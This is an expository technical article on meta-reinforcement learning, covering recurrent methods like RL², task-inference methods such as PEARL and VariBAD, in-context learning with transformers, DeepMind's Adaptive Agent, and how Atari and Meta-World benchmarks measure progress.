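# Meta-learning, fast weights and architecture search in deep reinforcement learning

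## Learning within a task and learning across tasks

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which one training process improves another. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network until it does a single task well, such as playing a particular video game. Meta-learning uses many related tasks to adjust the network, or the procedure that trains it, until the network can learn further tasks of the same sort from little experience. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) defines conventional machine learning as improving a model's predictions over many data points, and meta-learning as improving the learning algorithm itself over many rounds of learning. Much of the interest in meta-learning comes from deep reinforcement learning, whose methods can reach great skill but usually need far more practice than a person does.

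### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an *agent*, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error in an *environment*. At each time step it receives the current *state*, chooses an *action*, and then receives a numerical *reward* and the next state. Its *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and learning means changing the network's parameters, or weights. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to an end.

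A toy task from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates these terms. A point moves on a plane and has to reach a goal somewhere in a unit square. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) specifies that the state is the point's current position, the action is a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1, and the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. An episode ends when the point comes within 0.01 of the goal, or after 100 steps. If the goal is at (0.3, 0.4), a point at (0, 0) receives a reward of −0.25, and a point at (0.1, 0) receives −0.20. The state doesn't include the goal's position, so the agent can locate the goal only through the rewards.

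The agent tries to maximise its *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. In the toy task, V(s) rises towards zero as the point nears the goal under any sensible policy.

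Some methods learn values and pick the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly by following the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters φ most increases the expected return J:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

A policy-gradient method runs some episodes, then raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. This return is noisy because it also depends on every later action and on luck, so one episode is weak evidence about any one choice. Subtracting the value function from the return helps, because an action is then reinforced only when it does better than expected, but the estimate is still rough.

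That noise is one reason why deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience. Rewards also score what the agent did without showing what it should have done, so the agent has to try actions of unknown value. And a network usually starts from random weights, so it has to learn even that pushing left moves the point left. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) followed the usual protocol of 200 million video frames of training per Atari game, which is about 38 days of non-stop play at 60 frames a second. The people in their study practised for 10 to 15 minutes.

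Newer agents need much less experience. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports an agent that comes close to the usual human reference score, averaged over 26 Atari games, after roughly two hours of play on each, but it still learns every game from scratch.

Nearly all of this practice is avoidable in the toy task. Because the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal, the difference between the rewards at two positions gives a linear equation in the goal's coordinates. The readings −0.25 at (0, 0) and −0.20 at (0.1, 0) put the goal's horizontal coordinate at 0.3, and a reading of −0.13 at (0.1, 0.1) puts the vertical one at 0.4. A learner with this method built in needs two moves to locate the goal. An ordinary algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions on a task of this kind, according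 to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023). The method is the same for every goal position, so a learner could in principle acquire it from experience with other goals.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) starts from a *task distribution*, the collection of related tasks from which training and test tasks come. In the toy case, each goal position is one task. The agent faces one task per *trial*, a series of episodes across which it keeps its memory. The *inner loop* is the learning within a trial, as the agent works out where the goal is. The *outer loop* is the slower training across many trials, which makes the inner loop better at finding the goal.

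Beck and colleagues write the inner loop as a function f that turns the data D from a trial into the parameters φ of a policy, so that φ = f(D). The function has parameters of its own, the *meta-parameters* θ, and only the outer loop changes those. The general objective is then to choose θ so that the expected loss is as small as possible after K "shots" of adaptation to a randomly drawn task T:

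$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_T(\phi_K)\,\big], \qquad \phi_K = f_\theta(D_K)$$

Here p(T) is the task distribution, D_K is the data from the K shots, and the loss is measured on fresh data from the same task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses this scheme for both supervised and reinforcement learning. A shot is a labelled example in image classification and an episode in reinforcement learning, where the loss is minus the expected return.

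The choice of K changes what the agent learns to do. With K = 1, only the episodes after the first count, so the point can use the first to take measurements anywhere. With K = 0, every step counts, so a good inner loop has to measure while it travels. Leaving early episodes uncounted rewards bolder exploration, which is fine in a simulator but less so in a real kitchen or factory.

In each cycle of *meta-training*, the outer loop draws a goal, lets the inner loop adapt to it, measures the result and changes θ so that the next adaptation goes better. *Meta-testing* uses tasks that were not used in meta-training. The meta-parameters stay frozen, the inner loop adapts over its K episodes on each new task, and the score comes from further episodes without adaptation. A large performance gap between training tasks and test tasks is a sign of *meta-overfitting*, which means the learner has absorbed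 quirks of its training tasks that do not carry over. Hospedales and colleagues call the problem relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks.

Meta-training produces a learner that adapts quickly, but it takes much more data than learning one task. The learner is also fitted to its training tasks and may do worse on others. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that must cope with a different layout and different appliances in every home. Meta-training in many practice kitchens takes a lot of data, but it happens only once, and each customer then gets a robot that adapts quickly. Meta-training is usually not worthwhile for a robot that will work in only one kitchen.

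### Multi-task training, transfer and fine-tuning

Several related methods also use experience from more than one task. Meta-learning differs from them in its objective, which measures how well a learner performs after adapting.

Multi-task training produces one policy for a known set of tasks, and the policy normally receives the identity of its current task as an input. A policy that receives the goal's coordinates can move the point directly to the goal. If its only input is the point's current position, about the best it can do is move to the middle of the square and wait, which gives an average reward of −1/6 per step. A meta-RL agent gets no task label either, but it has the history of the trial and must learn to infer the goal from it.

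Transfer means reusing what a network learned on one task for another, most often by *fine-tuning*, which continues ordinary training on the new task. The original training didn't measure how easily the network would learn something else afterwards. A point agent trained only to reach a goal in the top right corner will head for that corner every time, and fine-tuning must first undo this behaviour. The distinction between transfer and meta-learning is less clear than it used to be, since very large models now show adaptive abilities that, as Hoppmann and Scholz observe, researchers previously had to engineer with special training schemes.

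### What the outer loop learns

Methods differ mainly in their choice of meta-parameters, which the objective leaves open. In one family, the meta-parameters are the weights of a network with memory, and the inner loop consists only of that memory filling up with observations and rewards. In another, they are an initialisation, meaning starting weights from which a step or two of policy gradient can turn the point towards any goal. In a third, the outer loop learns the rule for writing *fast weights*, which are connection strengths that the network changes while it processes its input. The outer loop can also learn the update rule, the procedure that turns experience into parameter changes, which researchers otherwise design by hand. Or it can choose the architecture, meaning the network's layers and how they connect.

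Trials also vary in length. Memory and initialisation methods are mostly designed to adapt within a few episodes. Learned update rules tend to run for hundreds of episodes or more, and some researchers meta-learn these rules while training on a single hard task, without a task distribution.

Most of these ideas predate deep learning. Hospedales and colleagues trace the field to two independent works from 1987. Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them, and Geoffrey Hinton and a co-author proposed giving each connection a slow weight and a fast one. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt's 1998 book *Learning to Learn* collected the early work under a name that is still used. Proposals to train meta-learners by gradient descent followed in 2001, and the first use in reinforcement learning came soon after. Most of the meta-RL literature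 dates from after 2016, when deep networks and large simulators made it practical to train on thousands of tasks.

### How researchers measure progress

Atari 2600 games have been a standard test since *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) proposed them as a platform for general agents. Raw points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a *human-normalised score*:

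$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A human-normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a human in Breakout, so an agent with 16.1 points gets 0.5 and an agent with 300 gets more than 10. In Private Eye, the human reference is 69,571 points, so an agent with 1,000 gets 0.014.

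Averages can be misleading when scores are this spread out. *The Reactor* (2017) points out that the mean gives more weight to games that computers play well and people play badly, while the median doesn't reflect progress on the hardest games. Many recent papers report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs and averages the rest. A popular variant, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 steps of interaction (the two hours of play mentioned above) on each of 26 games.

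A human-normalised score above 1 is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because papers disagree on who the human was. The Pong paper calls the reference player a professional, Feigenbaum and colleagues speak of average human performance, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes a beginner. The 2019 paper also calculates a median normalised score of 44 for human world records. The usual protocol trains and tests an agent on the same game, so the score measures learning within one task. Blüml and colleagues found that agents did markedly worse on altered versions of games they had mastered, including versions that people handled easily. Atari results are relevant to meta-learning when they test whether an update rule or architecture obtained elsewhere still works on Atari games.

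Meta-World tests adaptation to new tasks directly. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, built 50 kinds of manipulation task for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, pushing a block or inserting a peg. Within each kind, the positions of objects and goals vary. An attempt generally succeeds if the object ends up within a small distance, such as 5 centimetres, of its target. Their three meta-learning splits ask for different amounts of generalisation:

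| Split | Meta-training | Meta-testing | What is new at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One kind of task, 50 arrangements of object and goal | The same kind, 50 other arrangements | New instances |
| ML10 | 10 kinds of task | 5 other kinds | Held-out task families |
| ML45 | 45 kinds of task | 5 other kinds | Held-out task families |

ML1 is the toy task with a robot arm, in which the agent must find a hidden goal by trial and error. ML10 and ML45 test the agent on different kinds of task from those it trained on, much as if the point had been trained to reach goals and then had to circle one. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of an agent that learns to close a drawer during meta-training and has to open one at test. Yu and colleagues limited the difference by deliberately choosing training tasks that resemble the test tasks in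 structure. The test set is also small, with five held-out families, so an agent that succeeds completely on one and fails on the rest scores 20 per cent.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the reward functions in the Meta-World benchmark had changed without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the old rewards climbed to about 1,200 per step and the new ones stop at 10, so published results from the two versions are not comparable. Their release includes both versions, explicitly labelled. In their own tests, an agent gets 10 episodes to adapt before scoring begins.

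Papers also differ on when the goal is hidden. McLean and colleagues describe it as blanked out in meta-RL generally, whereas *METTA* (2026) follows what it calls the standard convention, hiding the goal in ML1 but showing it in the harder splits, ML10 and ML45. Under that convention, an agent on the harder splits has to work out which kind of task it faces and how the object behaves, but doesn't have to search for the target.

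## Agents that adapt through recurrent memory

A network with memory can learn within a trial while its weights stay fixed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed this for deep reinforcement learning in November 2016. Both used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network that then behaves as a second, faster learning algorithm. The method is now usually called RL², a name that refers to the two learning algorithms.

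### How RL² works

A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers, its *hidden state*, and recomputes it at every step from the previous hidden state and the new input. An ordinary policy network receives only the current state s. In RL² the input also includes the last action a, the reward r that followed it, and a flag d that equals 1 if an episode has just ended:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

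The network receives each action together with its reward, so its hidden state can record which actions led to reward. The end-of-episode flag lets the network distinguish resets from movement. In the toy task where a point must find a hidden goal, for example, the flag indicates that the jump back to the start at the end of an episode isn't an effect of the last velocity.

The hidden state h starts empty in each trial and carries over from one episode to the next. The outer loop, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, adjusts the slow weights θ to raise the expected return of the whole trial, which corresponds to K = 0 in the general objective. Because returns are summed over the trial, steps spent searching in the first episode get credit for a quicker second one, which they would not if each episode were scored separately. At meta-test time, all adaptation happens in h.

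### A two-armed example

The simplest test of such an agent is a *bandit* problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose there are two arms, A and B. One pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and a coin flip before each trial decides which arm has the higher probability.

The first pull is a guess, with an average reward of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, there is a 0.9 probability that the good arm is the one just pulled if it gave a reward, or the other one if it didn't. So the agent should pull the same arm again after a reward and switch otherwise, which gives the second pull an average reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

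A network with a single memory cell can carry out this rule. Let a be +1 for arm A and −1 for arm B, let r be 1 or 0, and start each trial with h = 0. The fixed weights implement

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + a_{t-1}(2r_{t-1} - 1), \qquad \pi(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w h_t}}$$

with a large positive w. A win on A or a loss on B raises h by 1, and the opposite results lower it by 1. After a win on A, h is 1 and the network almost certainly picks A again. After a loss on A, h is −1 and it picks B. The same weights produce both behaviours.

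The cell also does better than the simple rule from the fourth pull on. After two wins and a loss on A, h is still 1, so the network stays with A where the simple rule would switch. The simple rule, which uses only the last result, averages 0.82 on every pull after the first. The cell, which keeps count, averages 0.82 on the second and third pulls and 0.88 on the fourth, then approaches 0.9.

The network learns these weights through training. At first, its choices depend little on past rewards, and a fixed preference for one arm gains nothing because each arm is the good one in half the trials. If the network follows the stay-or-switch rule with probability q on the second pull, it earns 0.18 + 0.64q on average on that pull. Any small change in the weights that raises q therefore also raises the average return, so the policy gradient can increase q from the beginning of training.

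Wang and colleagues trained agents on this pair of arms, using a recurrent network with 48 units and trials of 100 pulls. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, as it must if the network learns through its hidden state.

### What the first experiments found

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits whose arms had independent payout chances, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with human-designed bandit algorithms, including the Gittins index, which is optimal for endless bandits with discounted rewards, and UCB1, which favours arms with few pulls. The table gives the average total reward in three of their nine settings.

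| Setting | Random | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the hand-designed algorithms on short trials but did worse than them in the hardest setting. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins method, and it performed as well as Gittins. The network could therefore represent a good enough learning algorithm, and the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning in the outer loop.

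Their larger test was a first-person maze with a hidden target. The agent had two episodes in each maze, with the same layout and target position. In new small mazes, successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. The second run took no more steps than the first in 92 per cent of small mazes, but in only 71 per cent of mazes larger than any in training. Sometimes the agent found the target in the first episode but searched for it again in the second. Results varied greatly with the random starting weights, and these figures come from the best training run.

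Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with structure that a general-purpose algorithm would miss. Agents trained on linked arms, where one arm's chance of reward is 1 minus the other's, did about as well as the Gittins index on linked arms. On independent arms, they did worse than agents trained on independent arms. One would expect this from the memory cell above, which counts every loss on A as evidence for B. That inference works when exactly one arm is good, but not on independent arms, since both might be bad.

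Another experiment copied a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys learned that one of two unfamiliar objects always hid food. In each trial, the agent saw two new images, one of which consistently earned a reward. Trained agents guessed on the first attempt and chose correctly after that, even with images they had not seen in training. But only 43 per cent of training runs reached this level, even with the best settings and a larger network.

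Some of the early weakness came from the training algorithms of the time. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) retrained RL² with a newer policy-gradient method and got much better results on simulated robots than earlier papers had reported. Hoppmann and Scholz call RL² the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners, a line of work they trace through to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

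### The Bayes-adaptive ideal

There is a best possible way to behave in a trial, given the task distribution. At each moment the agent's history implies a *belief* b, a probability for every task it might be facing. In the two-armed example the belief that A is the good arm is 9^h/(9^h + 1), so the memory cell holds everything the agent needs. A *Bayes-adaptive* policy chooses actions from the state and the belief together. With k steps left, and ignoring discounting, the best attainable return is

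$$V_k(s,b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim b}\big[\, r + V_{k-1}(s', b') \,\big]$$

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken the new observation into account. An action can be valuable for its reward r or because it leads to a more useful belief b′. Information counts only as far as it raises later reward, so the policy doesn't investigate details that make no difference to its return.

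The linked arms don't show this trade-off, because both are equally informative. Wang and colleagues built a bandit that does. Nine of its eleven arms give a reward of 1, a hidden target arm gives 5, and the last arm gives between 0.1 and 1, with the exact reward identifying the target. A random guess among the first ten arms yields 1.4 on average, while the informative arm yields only 0.55. With one pull left, guessing is better. With five pulls, starting with the informative arm yields an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while trying the other arms one by one until the target turns up yields 11. Their trained agent pulled the informative arm first and then went straight to the target.

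*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an RL² network will behave like the Bayes-optimal policy if it reaches the optimum of its training objective. That objective is the average return over the task distribution, and by definition no policy based on the agent's history can beat the Bayes-optimal one on that average. Computing the Bayes-optimal policy directly is intractable for all but the smallest problems, because the planner has to consider every belief the agent might come to hold, whereas RL² needs only sample tasks to train on. According to Beck and colleagues, both theory and experiments confirm that meta-trained agents learn Bayes-optimal behaviour in bandits. In larger problems, however, training may stop well short of the optimum, as it did with 50 arms.

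### Inferring the task explicitly

In RL², reward is the only training signal that shapes the hidden state into something like a belief about the task. *Task inference* methods instead train a separate part of the agent, the encoder, to produce such a belief.

PEARL, the method of Rakelly and colleagues, summarises the task in a short vector z. Its encoder turns each recorded transition, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, into a bell curve over possible values of z. Multiplying the curves gives the current belief:

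$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu(c_n),\, \sigma^2(c_n)\big)$$

Each transition c adds evidence, and transitions with a smaller variance σ² count for more. Their order makes no difference, which suits tasks whose rules don't change during a trial. The encoder learns from the value function's errors, so z comes to hold what helps predict future return. A penalty keeps the belief close to a standard normal distribution unless the evidence justifies moving it, which discourages the encoder from memorising details of the training tasks.

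At the start of each episode, PEARL samples one z from this belief and gives the policy only that sample. The policy acts as if the guess were true until the episode ends. PEARL then updates the belief and samples again. In the toy task, the point would head for one plausible goal per episode. This strategy, called *posterior sampling*, is easier to learn than Bayes-adaptive behaviour because the policy only has to master tasks it treats as known.

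Posterior sampling gives up some reward, though. After one win in the two-armed example, it still picks the other arm one time in ten, so the average reward on the second pull is 0.76 instead of 0.82. In the bandit with the clue, it never pulls the informative arm, because whichever target it guesses, some arm gives a reward of 5.

PEARL mainly reduced the amount of data needed for meta-training. Most earlier methods could learn only from data that the current policy had just collected, whereas PEARL reuses old data to train its policy and value function. On six families of simulated walking and running tasks, it needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples than earlier methods, including RL². The encoder still has to learn from recent data, because old data differs too much from what the agent will collect in a new task.

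Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, gave the policy the belief itself. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a task vector m. During meta-training, a second network, the decoder, has to predict every next state and reward in the trial from m, including those still to come. The encoder and decoder maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\big\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

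where τ is the whole trial and τ₍:t₎ the part seen so far. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second penalises the distance between the new belief and the previous one, so beliefs move only when the evidence improves the predictions. Because the targets include the future, the encoder has to learn what the history implies about places the agent hasn't visited yet. The policy receives the state together with the mean and variance, so it can behave differently when it is unsure. At meta-test time the decoder is no longer needed. Without the decoder and its objective, VariBAD would reduce to RL².

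Zintgraf and colleagues compared these strategies on a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, performs as well as an agent that was told the goal. Posterior sampling walks to one guessed cell per episode, often crossing cells it has already ruled out, and needs about six episodes to reach the same performance, while VariBAD reached it by the third. VariBAD's belief could also be read from its decoder's predictions, in which the chance of reward dropped to zero in each cell that the agent had visited and found empty.

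On simulated robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did well from the third. RL² learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD, and did clearly worse on one of the four tests. In two of the tests, the robot only had to work out whether to run forwards or backwards, which a few rewards can reveal, so those results show fast adaptation to an easy problem. The choice between PEARL and VariBAD depends on whether mistakes in the first episodes matter. Beck and colleagues later noted that models like VariBAD's decoder can also generate imagined tasks for extra training.

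### Where recurrent memory fails

A recurrent network has to fit its whole history into a hidden state of fixed size and overwrite that state at every step. If training doesn't reward it for keeping a piece of evidence, the evidence is likely to disappear. Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024) describe an example in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*. On each turn the agent either observes a bandit's outcome without earning anything, or bets without seeing the result. A random disturbance sometimes replaces the chosen bet with another, at a rate that varies from block to block. The higher the rate, the less the agent gains from observing. Standard meta-trained networks failed to adjust to this rate, and their hidden states didn't clearly represent it. Networks with one extra output, trained to predict how much control they had, did represent it and performed much like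 people.

Sparse reward is a different problem, because it can leave exploration with no training signal. In the two-armed example, a little more of the right behaviour always earned a little more reward. In the bandit with the clue, an untrained network can't yet use the clue, so pulling the informative arm earns it 0.85 less than guessing, and the policy gradient teaches it to avoid the action it needs. Beck and colleagues describe the same circular problem for their robot chef, which has no reason to search for ingredients until it can cook and can't learn to cook until it has found them. Wang and colleagues overcame the problem in their small bandit with the help of a bonus for random behaviour, which they gradually removed during training.

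Larger problems require more help with exploration during meta-training. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on tasks that reward the agent only near the goal, but they meta-trained it with a reward for getting closer, because meta-training on the sparse reward would have meant solving many hard exploration problems from scratch. HyperX, an extension of VariBAD, gives the agent one bonus for reaching new combinations of state and belief and another where the decoder predicts badly. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training so that they don't distort the final policy. DREAM, another method in the survey by Beck and colleagues, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. It rewards the explorer for finding the information the exploiter needs, so the explorer can learn before the exploiter performs well, but it requires a description of each training task.

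Long trials are hard for the outer loop even when rewards are frequent. To learn that an early observation matters, training has to pass a gradient back through every step since then, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.95, only 0.6 per cent of the signal is left after 100 steps, and factors above 1 make it explode. Researchers often pass the gradient back through only part of the trial. Wang and colleagues used 100 steps in their version of Harlow's experiment, where a trial could last 3,600 steps. In Duan and colleagues' tests on small random environments with ten states, RL² beat the best hand-designed algorithm by 156 to 150 when trials had 10 episodes, but lost by 1,914 to 1,974 when they had 100.

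Better initialisation helps, as does using the recurrent network to generate the policy network's weights instead of only giving it an input. A more radical change is to replace the compressed history with a transformer memory, which keeps many past steps available so that the agent can look up the relevant ones when it chooses an action. This takes more computation as the history gets longer.

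## Transformers and language agents that learn from their context

A transformer keeps a representation of every step in its *context*, the stretch of recent input that it can process at once, and combines these representations through *attention*. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each step. The output for a step is a weighted average of the values of earlier steps, with the most weight on steps whose keys match its query. In the toy task with the hidden goal, the output for a step in the third episode can directly use information from the step in the first episode when the point came close to the goal.

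*In-context learning* means improving at a task by using the recent history as input, while the weights stay fixed. RL² already did this with a recurrent network, which the outer loop trained using reward. A transformer can also learn to do this by imitation.

### Imitating the way another agent learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a separate agent from scratch on each of many tasks and recorded everything it observed, did and received, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. A transformer then learned to predict every action in these recordings from the history before it:

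$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \,\big|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here n is the number of tasks, h is the history recorded up to that point and o is the current observation. The transformer doesn't interact with any environment during this training. The recorded agents keep improving, so to predict their next actions it has to infer a slightly better policy than the one in its context. At meta-test time the context starts empty. The transformer acts, adds the results to its context and acts again, and its performance improves much as the recorded agents' did.

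This only works if the context spans several episodes. Within a single episode, a recorded agent plays at a roughly constant level, so the best prediction is that it will continue at that level. Laskin and colleagues found that near-optimal learning required contexts of two to four episodes. When they trained the same transformer only on recordings of experts, it failed to learn in most environments, because an expert's history contains no learning to imitate.

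In a set of dark grid rooms with invisible goals, Algorithm Distillation matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps, and in a 3D water maze it came within 13 per cent of RL²'s performance. One of the grid tasks, finding a hidden key and then a hidden door, has 6,561 variants. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and was close to optimal on the rest too.

A bandit test differed more from the training data. In training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95 per cent of the time, and this was reversed at test. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB, the hand-designed algorithm that had produced its training recordings, while RL² failed. A likely reason is that UCB tries every arm whatever the odds, and the transformer learned to do the same. Training an agent to maximise reward instead encourages it to ignore arms that rarely give any.

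The transformer also needed fewer steps than the agents it imitated, partly because of how the experiment counts experience. The original algorithms pooled data from up to 100 parallel copies of an agent, whereas the transformer imitated the history of one copy. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speed-up with a single-copy algorithm by keeping only every tenth episode of its history, which taught the transformer to make ten episodes' progress in one. The original agents still finished with slightly higher scores.

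### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, left out the learning histories. To train their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they drew a random task, a set D of interactions with it, a state s, and the best action a* in that state. The transformer M learns to predict the best action from the rest:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta\big(a^* \,\big|\, s,\, D_j\big)\Big]$$

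D_j contains the first j interactions, so the model is trained on both small and large amounts of evidence. The method requires the best action in every training task as a label, but labels from separately trained agents worked almost as well.

Nothing in this objective asks for exploration, yet the trained model explores. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the true probability that each action is the best one, given the data:

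$$P(a^* \mid s, D) = \sum_{T} p(T \mid D)\; \pi^*_T(a^* \mid s)$$

where π*_T is the optimal policy for task T. Drawing an action from this distribution amounts to posterior sampling, the strategy that PEARL uses. The transformer has no separate encoder for its belief about the task, which *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes as implicit. More interactions concentrate the belief on the true task, and exploration fades.

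Lee and colleagues took the model's most likely action when it had a fixed dataset, but sampled an action when it had to collect its own data, because an agent that always takes the most likely action can get stuck on an arm that gave high rewards by chance. Like PEARL, the method doesn't learn to pull arms that are informative but never the best action, because those arms never appear as labels.

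Lee and colleagues proved the equivalence with posterior sampling under strong conditions. The transformer must fit its training distribution perfectly, and the interactions in D must come from a process without inside knowledge of the task, which rules out expert demonstrations. In tasks with several steps per episode, the model must also receive its own earlier actions in the current episode, so that it sticks to one guess about the task. The version they tested on such tasks doesn't receive these actions, so it only approximates posterior sampling.

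For small tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the theory bounds the total expected shortfall from optimal play over K episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, it grows no faster than

$$C\, H^{3/2}\, S \sqrt{AK}$$

The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The constant C is the largest ratio of a task's probability at test time to its probability in training. If a test task had zero probability in training, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

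On bandits with five arms, the transformer performed as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, the bandit version of posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues then used bandits whose arms share hidden features, with training data from an algorithm that ignores those features. The transformer still learned this structure and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that receives the features as input. In a dark room with 20 held-out goals, it used a record of random moves, with an average return of 1.1, to produce a policy with a return of 61.5. It also learned faster than Algorithm Distillation when it collected its own data. However, the held-out goals are new instances of a familiar kind of task. Researchers have since scaled supervised methods like these to many domains, in models such as Vintix (2025) and Vintix II.

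### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which is essentially RL² with a large transformer as its memory and a very large supply of tasks. AdA doesn't need recordings of other agents learning, or examples of the best actions.

The tasks come from XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that the agent views in first person. Each task has a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of *production rules*. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects as soon as the two are near each other. Some or all of a task's rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine, and a wrong combination may use up something it needs. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and a training trial has one to six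 episodes.

Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. An automatic curriculum therefore estimates the agent's *regret* on each new task, which is the gap between its return and the best possible one, and keeps the tasks with the highest estimates for training. As the agent improves, harder tasks replace the easier ones. Training begins with a distillation phase of four billion steps, in which AdA also learns to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained agent.

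The main single-player version has 353 million parameters, of which 169 million are in the transformer, and a two-player version has 533 million. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. That is more than a century of play at 30 frames a second, even if each step is only one frame.

AdA's score rose with extra episodes on over 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. The DeepMind team also compared it with people on 30 held-out tasks designed by hand. Both improved from episode to episode, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that XLand rarely generates. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are better evidence than the scores themselves.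 They show that AdA adapts to new tasks about as quickly as people do, though it has had far more practice in XLand than any person.

The team then varied one component at a time, with a single training run for each variant. These are the main results:

| Component | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Plain recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, transformer | The plain network did not adapt; adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance |
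| Curriculum | Random tasks or selected tasks | Selection did far better, both on the first episode and after several |
| Model size | 6 to 265 million transformer parameters | Larger models scored higher, especially after several episodes |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool helped, and helped the larger model more |
| Distillation | Training from scratch or with a teacher | A student overtook a teacher of the same size, even counting the teacher's experience as its own |

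The plain recurrent network failed, which fits the weaknesses of RL² on long trials. Larger models were not always the best choice for a fixed computing budget.

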